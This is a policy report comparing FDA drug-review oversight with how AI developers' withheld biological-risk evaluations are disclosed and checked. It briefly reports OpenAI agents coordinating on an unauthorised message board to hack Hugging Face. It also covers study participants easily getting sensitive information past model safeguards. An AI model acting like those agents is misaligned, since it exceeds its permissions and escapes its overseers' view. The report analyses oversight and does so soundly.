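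The petition calls the same effect free-riding. A competitor could learn from a letter what the first company spent years and much money finding out, and bad publicity might deter investors from funding a drug that could still win approval. As with old trial files, the free-riding objection is weak once the sponsor has abandoned the drug, particularly if the letter describes a danger to patients.

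EMA already publishes more about its refusals than the FDA does. It usually issues an assessment report or a public explanation when it refuses a drug or a sponsor withdraws an application. Lenarczyk and colleagues propose that the FDA set a deadline for posting its rejection letters, publish a neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable, and gradually release older letters. Sponsors would have a short period to mark the passages they wanted removed and justify each one, and the FDA would make the final decision, much as EMA does with trial reports.

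Their proposal would meet the petition's demand for notice without giving sponsors a veto, but only a new rule or an act of Congress can resolve the conflict with the FDA's current regulations. Congress will have a chance to act by the end of September 2027, when the law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies is due for renewal.

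## Review deadlines, industry fees and regulatory capture

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act is due for renewal in 2027. Congress passed it in 1992, when the FDA had too few staff to review drugs quickly. Drug companies agreed to pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by set deadlines. Critics object that the FDA now depends on money from the companies it judges and works to deadlines that those companies helped to set.

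### Who pays for drug review

A sponsor pays a fee when it submits an application, whatever the FDA later decides. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists this fee as $4.6 million for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that doesn't. Sponsors also pay about $417,000 a year for each approved product. The FDA exempts many drugs for rare diseases and waives the fee for a small company's first application. In the 2025 fiscal year, exemptions and waivers covered the equivalent of 51 of 119 full applications, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

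Industry fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug review in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, and taxpayers paid the rest. The law allows the FDA to collect fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, so the agency would lose the fees if Congress cut that spending below the minimum. The minimum is based on what the FDA spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

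About 80% of fee revenue comes from annual fees on approved products. A formula in the law determines each year's revenue target, and the FDA sets its fees to meet it, so approving another drug mainly spreads the same total over more products rather than earning the agency more. The fees also go into a common pool. Unlike an AI developer hiring an external evaluator, a sponsor cannot choose who reviews its drug.

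### How the FDA and industry agree on deadlines

The fee law expires every five years, which gives companies more influence than any single payment does. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with industry groups and sets them out in a commitment letter. The main goals are to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that could be a major advance) within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the review period now starts 60 days after submission. A refusal, sent as a complete response letter, counts as a decision, so the agency can meet a deadline without approving the drug.

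Congress has generally accepted these agreements unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose most of its budget for drug review.

The FDA consults patient and consumer groups separately from industry. In April 2026, when its talks with industry were almost finished, it gave these groups an overview of the next agreement. According to the minutes (FDA 2026), some participants objected that the agreement had no measures of public health, such as whether the fees were producing safer drugs. Others complained that independent researchers could not attend the agency's planned meetings with industry about Sentinel, its system for monitoring drugs already on sale.

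The FDA published the proposed PDUFA VIII commitment letter in August 2026. It covers October 2027 to September 2032 and leaves the review deadlines unchanged (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). The main trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, support it. One new provision would let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, while a sponsor fixes problems that inspectors found at a factory. The agency would also hire an outside body to study first reviews. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the study's purpose as reducing avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, which does not include finding drugs that the FDA should have refused.

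The FDA also wants Congress to halve the application fee for sponsors that include data from a Phase 1 trial begun in the United States after 1 October 2027. Another proposal would reserve money to rebuild the review staff, since the agency's drug centre lost nearly a fifth of its employees to layoffs and resignations in 2025.

### Capture, dependence and reputation

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery if officials hope for a job in the industry, rely on its money to fund their agency, or deal with its staff so often that they come to share its view of what is reasonable.

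A regulator can also favour a company because it depends on that company for evidence, as when Merck sent the FDA an understated count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx. The remedy for this dependence is to give regulators the power to demand the data and enough staff to check it. Better data will not help much if the regulator is captured, because officials will read the same evidence more leniently when it comes from a company with influence over them.

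In some cases, such as eteplirsen and aducanumab, senior officials approved a drug after reading their own reviewers' objections, so missing data cannot explain the decision. Regulatory capture could explain it, but so could pressure from patients' families or a sincere belief that desperate patients should have the choice.

Another account comes from the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the public, so officials try to avoid mistakes that would damage it. The agency is cautious because journalists can identify the victims of a dangerous drug much more easily than the people who die waiting for a useful one. Patients can change this by organising, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s when they protested against slow approvals.

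Both theories can explain why the FDA is slow to act against a drug it has approved, since acting would cost the company money and require the FDA to admit a mistake. Refusals are harder to explain by capture. In one study, the FDA turned down half of 302 new drugs at first review. An industry-controlled agency would not do this, although industry could still influence the closer decisions.

Marcia Angell, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, has argued that the FDA became too close to industry. She wrote a critical review of Carpenter's book, and the two then argued over it in *The New York Review of Books*. Carpenter replied that the agency's new leaders had dismissed medical device regulators, reopened old device approvals and more than doubled the number of warning letters about consumer advertising since 2008. These actions show that the FDA could still act against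 companies, but they would also be expected if earlier leaders had been too lenient.

Under the user-fee program, the FDA reports each year how many review deadlines it met, which gives it another way to fail in public. If Carpenter is right that the agency acts to protect its reputation, we would expect officials to hurry to finish reviews as a deadline approaches, even if industry has no influence over them.

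### Safety problems after deadline approvals

Carpenter tested the effect of deadlines in 2008 with Harvard professor of medicine Jerry Avorn and medical student Evan James Zucker. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they collected the approval times of all new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and looked for changes after the deadlines began. They reported that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a new boxed warning, compared with 3% of drugs approved at other times.

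The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers and sent a detailed letter to *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, also pointed out that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*).

Carpenter responded with a 151-page memo and released the raw data. In the memo, the team admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, though Carpenter said the FDA's list had missed many too. After the corrections, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight*. The rate for near-deadline drugs was now about three times that of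 the others, down from nearly five times.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other group. If the near-deadline drugs had developed problems at the same rate as the others, about four would have been affected, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. A gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. But if four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.2).

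That kind of reclassification is plausible, because the two sides disagreed about which drugs the FDA had approved near a deadline. Carpenter's team put 28% of the drugs in this group, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". Part of the difference may come from drugs that needed more than one round of review, since each resubmission sets a new deadline.

In a follow-up study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also thought data from advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the link in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the paper contained clear data errors and did not account for obvious confounders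 (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result).

Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the economists worked for the agency under criticism and Carpenter was defending earlier work. That makes the separate study by Downing and colleagues useful, as it found the same link with approvals close to the deadline.

### Whether the deadlines cause the problems

Deadlines probably affect when the FDA approves drugs, but it is less clear that they make its decisions worse. Reviewers may rush and miss a danger. They may also approve the easy applications early and spend all the available time on drugs with a worrying side effect. Those drugs would have more safety problems later even if nobody had rushed.

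The 1997 renewal of the fee law could help separate these explanations because it shortened the standard deadline from 12 months to 10. If haste causes errors, the riskiest approvals should have moved from around the twelfth month to around the tenth. If difficult drugs simply take about a year to review, the riskiest approvals should still have come at about 12 months. But each period had so few withdrawals and boxed warnings that the comparison might be inconclusive.

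Even a clear result would be weak evidence for or against capture, because a fully taxpayer-funded regulator might make the same errors if Congress gave it the same deadlines. To test the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with different funding, or find a change in fees that left the deadlines the same.

### Reviewers' next jobs and advisers' ties

Some FDA reviewers later work for the companies whose drugs they reviewed. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, 2016) traced people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

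This is a high proportion, but drug companies are the obvious employers for people who know how to review drugs. The study did not examine whether these reviewers had been more lenient than their colleagues. The FDA could use its own files to compare their recommendations with those of reviewers who stayed and worked on the same applications.

The evidence on advisory committees is more direct, because members vote in public. In February 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell Vioxx again and 17 to 13 that a similar painkiller, Bextra, should stay on the market. *The New York Times* found that ten of the 32 members had ties to the drugs' makers, and that these ten voted nine to one in favor of each drug. Without their votes, both results would have been reversed. The FDA took Bextra off the market anyway, and Vioxx never returned.

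Larger studies found a smaller effect. In a 2006 paper in *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of drug advisory committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the margins somewhat less favourable to the drugs, but would not have changed the result of any vote.

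*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had about 50% higher odds of voting in its favor than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias. Payments may have changed some votes, but companies also tend to hire experts who already like their drugs. Either way, a committee with several members tied only to the sponsor will lean towards it.

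### The cost of slow review

In the 1970s and 1980s, Americans often waited longer than Europeans for new drugs, a gap critics called the drug lag. The average approval time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The trade group BIO argues in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) that industry fees largely ended the lag. This is plausible because the fees paid for more reviewers, but pressure from AIDS patients also pushed the FDA to move faster.

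Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year, and a faster review gets it to patients six months sooner, saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a hurried reviewer might also miss a side effect that would kill 6,000 people. The faster review saves lives on balance if it raises the chance of such a miss by less than about 17 percentage points (1,000 divided by 6,000). For a drug that would save only 100 lives a year, the limit is less than one point. Faster review is therefore easier to justify for a major advance than for a drug that resembles existing ones.

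In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) compared the benefits and harms of the whole fee programme. They estimated that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs sponsors later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years.

The estimate's upper limit on years of life lost looks too low. David Graham's figures for Vioxx imply at least 26,000 deaths, and if those patients would otherwise have lived three more years on average, that drug alone took at least 78,000 years of life. But nobody has shown that a longer review would have kept Vioxx off the market, since the trial results that revealed the danger came out after approval. The fees may well have saved lives on balance, though the estimate is too rough to prove it.

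### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which the agency would aim to decide on a drug in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists the original criteria, which included responding to a health crisis, meeting unmet medical needs and making drugs in the United States. The FDA later added affordability.

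Voucher holders could submit their applications in parts and talk to FDA staff more often. The review team made its recommendation to a council of senior officials, who discussed the drug. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

Some of this could save time without weakening the review, since staff can start on the early parts of an application while the sponsor finishes the rest. Reanalysing the data and inspecting trial sites are harder to speed up. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told the Associated Press that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months and lacked the resources to try. The AP story, which PBS carried as *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, also reported that managers had told staff working on an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps. Peter Stein, a former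 head of the FDA's office for new drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The FDA did not always keep to the timetable. Reuters reported delays in the reviews of several voucher drugs at a time when the agency had approved only one. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, found the delays reassuring because they meant that officials were willing to stop and ask questions.

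The fee deadlines apply to every sponsor, but officials awarded vouchers one at a time, by criteria that critics called opaque and open to political influence (Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026)). Some critics suspected that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lowering their prices. Lower prices help patients but have no bearing on whether a drug is safe. If companies can earn a faster review by pleasing politicians, reviewers face pressure from the government as well as the industry.

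Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme and had awarded no new vouchers since his departure. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, said the pilot was continuing and the agency was using comments from a June hearing to refine it. By November, 22 drugs had received vouchers and the FDA had approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than normal, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

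Those 12 approvals are not enough to establish whether the faster reviews were safe. Downing and colleagues found that safety problems often emerge years after approval. Even if none of the 12 drugs ever has a serious problem, the true rate for drugs reviewed this way could be as high as 22%, above the rate Carpenter's team found for approvals near a deadline. Career scientists have resumed control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

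## How withheld findings on AI and biological weapons are checked now

FDA reviewers may be hurried or overruled, but they see the sponsor's data, and the agency can keep a drug off the market. No US official has that power over AI models tested for biological risk. The company that builds the model usually runs the tests, decides how much of the results to publish, and chooses any outsiders who check them.

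### The evaluations and what developers withhold

The cheapest evaluation is a question set, or benchmark, which lets the developer compare the model's score with those of earlier models or human experts. Expert probing, often called red-teaming, takes specialists hours and depends on their judgement of how useful the model's advice would be. An uplift study is the closest to a drug trial, because one group works with the AI model and a comparison group has only the internet.

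| Evaluation | What developers tend to publish | What they tend to withhold | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model's average score | The questions and answers, and how staff got the best performance out of the model | Hazard; keeping the questions out of later models' training data |
| Expert probing | The experts' overall judgement | The experts' prompts and the model's replies | Hazard |
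| Uplift study | The size of the gain | The tasks, the marking scheme and participants' conversations with the model | Hazard |

Trade secrets, such as training methods and computing power, can affect all three. The reason a finding is withheld determines who could safely check it. A government biologist with security clearance can read a hazardous transcript that no journal should print. A leaked trade secret mainly harms the company, so showing it to a reviewer poses less risk to the public.

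### The Active Site trial

The largest published uplift study in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research group there, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

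Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using harmless stand-ins. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and filed their analysis plan before unblinding, and the people who judged success did not know which participants had used AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers, so the results are closer to what the models could do than to what an ordinary customer would get.

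Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. With so few successes, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had at least tripled the success rate. A diabetes drug with the same interval for heart attacks would have failed the FDA's 2008 rule, which required sponsors to rule out an 80% increase in risk before approval.

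The AI group did better on smaller measures. On the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.059 on a one-sided test for benefit). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues published both analyses, but a developer could have published only the one that supported the conclusion it wanted.

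The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They built the model after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks.

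The trial's main weakness now is its age. Developers have replaced the models it tested with much more capable ones, so its 2025 finding of a small benefit may no longer hold. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, so even a fast trial of this kind mostly produces results about models that developers are about to retire.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks that did not involve hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave people biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI answered four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those four.

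The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison between novices has problems too. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet, while the other 47 participants typically did one longer computing task each. Most of the ten were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them less reason to cheat, as the researchers mention, but also less reason to try hard without AI.

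The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. An uplift study can therefore underestimate the risk from people who are better at getting help from a model. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the gap between their results probably comes largely from differences in the tasks. In 2025, AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but not the practical skill.

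Developers run their own uplift studies. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that these results contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group, and five succeed with AI and two without. The ratio of success rates is 2.5, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 10. A developer that reports only the ratio omits that the results are consistent with both no effect and a tenfold increase.

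### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about their tests of AI models for biological weapons risks. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop it. The paper cites CONSORT, the medical reporting guideline, as a precedent, and Merck's handling of Vioxx as a warning.

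The first version covers question sets on chemical and biological risks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. A report should give the number of questions and an example, explain who marked the answers and how, and state which safeguards were switched on during testing. It should also compare the model with human experts and include a measure of uncertainty. Other criteria concern judgement, such as whether the developer named in advance a result that would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

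STREAM lets a developer leave out a detail that is too dangerous to publish. The criterion still counts as met if the developer shows the detail to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

Three of the researchers behind the standard, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, later scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Two of them scored most tests separately, then all three discussed the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

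For their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including eight fully. None gave an example question, fully described how staff had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

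Some of these omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the questions, later ran both models on a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier version had hidden this improvement, and finding it required access to the questions. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI did not break an established rule.

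Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and close to them on the rest. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test than the model had taken, so the comparison on that test favors the model. Even so, a reader who saw only the original chart could not tell that the model performed at about the level of experts.

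Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in so little detail that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. A single example with the dangerous parts removed would have helped. Caution does not explain every gap, because some of the missing details were already in the question sets' published papers.

These scores are a baseline, because the companies wrote all three reports before the standard existed. STREAM measures how fully a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test would score well if it were thoroughly documented. Experience in medicine suggests that a checklist needs someone to enforce it. The journals in the COMPare study had all endorsed CONSORT but still published many articles with undeclared changes.

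### Who does the checking

Company staff do most of the checking, and they sometimes find serious faults. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company then had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, read the messages people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders must rely on its account of how many dangerous conversations the model missed.

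Developers also bring in external evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. The company gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, explaining that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they review.

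Evaluators can have ties to developers besides equity. SecureBio wrote several of the question sets that developers use, and Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, helped Anthropic build one that appeared in the Claude Opus 4 report. This experience makes them better at spotting mistakes in how a developer ran a test, but less likely to conclude that the test itself measures the wrong thing.

Governments have the strongest claim to independence. The UK's AI Security Institute works with developers on the safety of their models. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader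 and had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and less than 1% of what the FDA spends on drug review.

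### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with its conditions in a letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the conditions are the same access as the company's own risk assessors, a route to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

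Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. They discussed having their own staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

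According to Stan's account of the Reuters story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

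The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, knowing how a developer trained a model could help a competitor copy it and help an evaluator judge what the model can do. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. If a developer alone decides which category a fact belongs to, it also decides how much of the evidence against its model the public sees.

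Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for outside verification. She was discussing the risk that humans lose control of AI. No one has settled how to measure that risk, she argues, so standards have to come from open argument over public evidence rather than from the private judgement of a few evaluators. The argument is weaker for biology, where McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement about which abilities would be dangerous, and where full publication could itself do harm. But biologists and developers still disagree about how well a high score on a question set indicates real-world risk, and confidential review alone will not settle that.

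### METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two METR investigations in 2026 show what evaluators accept in practice. They involved the same companies and the same kinds of secrets, though neither concerned biology.

The first followed a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own AI agents, which had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), theirs was the only outside investigation, they had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

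A fixed list of questions makes the work quicker but less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 could read the original forms, so they found adverse events that were missing from the sponsor's listings.

Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on how much access an evaluator needs. In one, a simulated developer sometimes passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, and the auditor had to spot the swaps. Access to the model's internal workings helped the auditor more than extra data or computing power did. The models were small programs built for the experiment, so the result may not hold for frontier systems, but it suggests that an evaluator who sees only the answers a developer hands over is easy to deceive.

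METR's second investigation had much better terms. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

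Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

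A committee of British MPs then asked for the redacted parts. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

The arrangement still caught something the public could not have seen. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. FDA staff found similar differences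 when they compared rejection letters with sponsors' press releases.

These reviews vary in scope. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and summarised the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, did not examine whether the company had been right to leave out its non-public evidence. Readers therefore have to check a review's scope before they treat it as an endorsement of what the developer withheld.

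### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must summarise those assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but they must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can compare the two versions if a dispute arises. The state also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but not the test results behind them, so officials cannot redo the calculations.

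Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition of such an incident is narrow and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The hack of Hugging Face did not meet that definition.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's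 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute among developers over the proposal.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. For now, the government relies on a voluntary pact of September 2026, in which President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". The AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

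The European Union's rules come closest to the confidential application a drug company files with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test the model. The public gets at most a summary of the report. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so any check that isn't finished by launch continues while people are already using the model.

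## Applying drug-review checks to withheld AI findings

A sponsor needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, so the agency can finish its checks before sales begin. Several researchers have considered whether AI oversight could work similarly.

### What the published proposals borrow

Carpenter, the political scientist who tested the effect of the FDA's deadlines, defines the FDA's system as two linked powers in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agency can make a company run experiments on a product, and it can keep the product off the market if the results aren't good enough. Much of its other influence depends on these two powers. Even a company with profitable drugs on sale has a reason to cooperate, because it will need approval for its next drug.

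Carpenter warns against simply copying this system for AI, mainly because a regulator might not be able to enforce testing and nobody can yet count AI disasters the way reviewers count liver injuries. Governments could start with registration and reporting, then use what they learn to decide whether to add an approval step. The FDA also developed in stages, working out many of its methods for judging efficacy before Congress made efficacy a condition of approval in 1962.

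The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, who did not settle whether AI needs its own agency. The institute considers approval the most valuable step because companies have the strongest reason to cooperate before they can sell anything. It also praises the FDA for requiring sponsors to document their work and for running its own analysis of their data. By contrast, AI companies that red-team their own models choose the measures themselves, and outsiders see little of the process.

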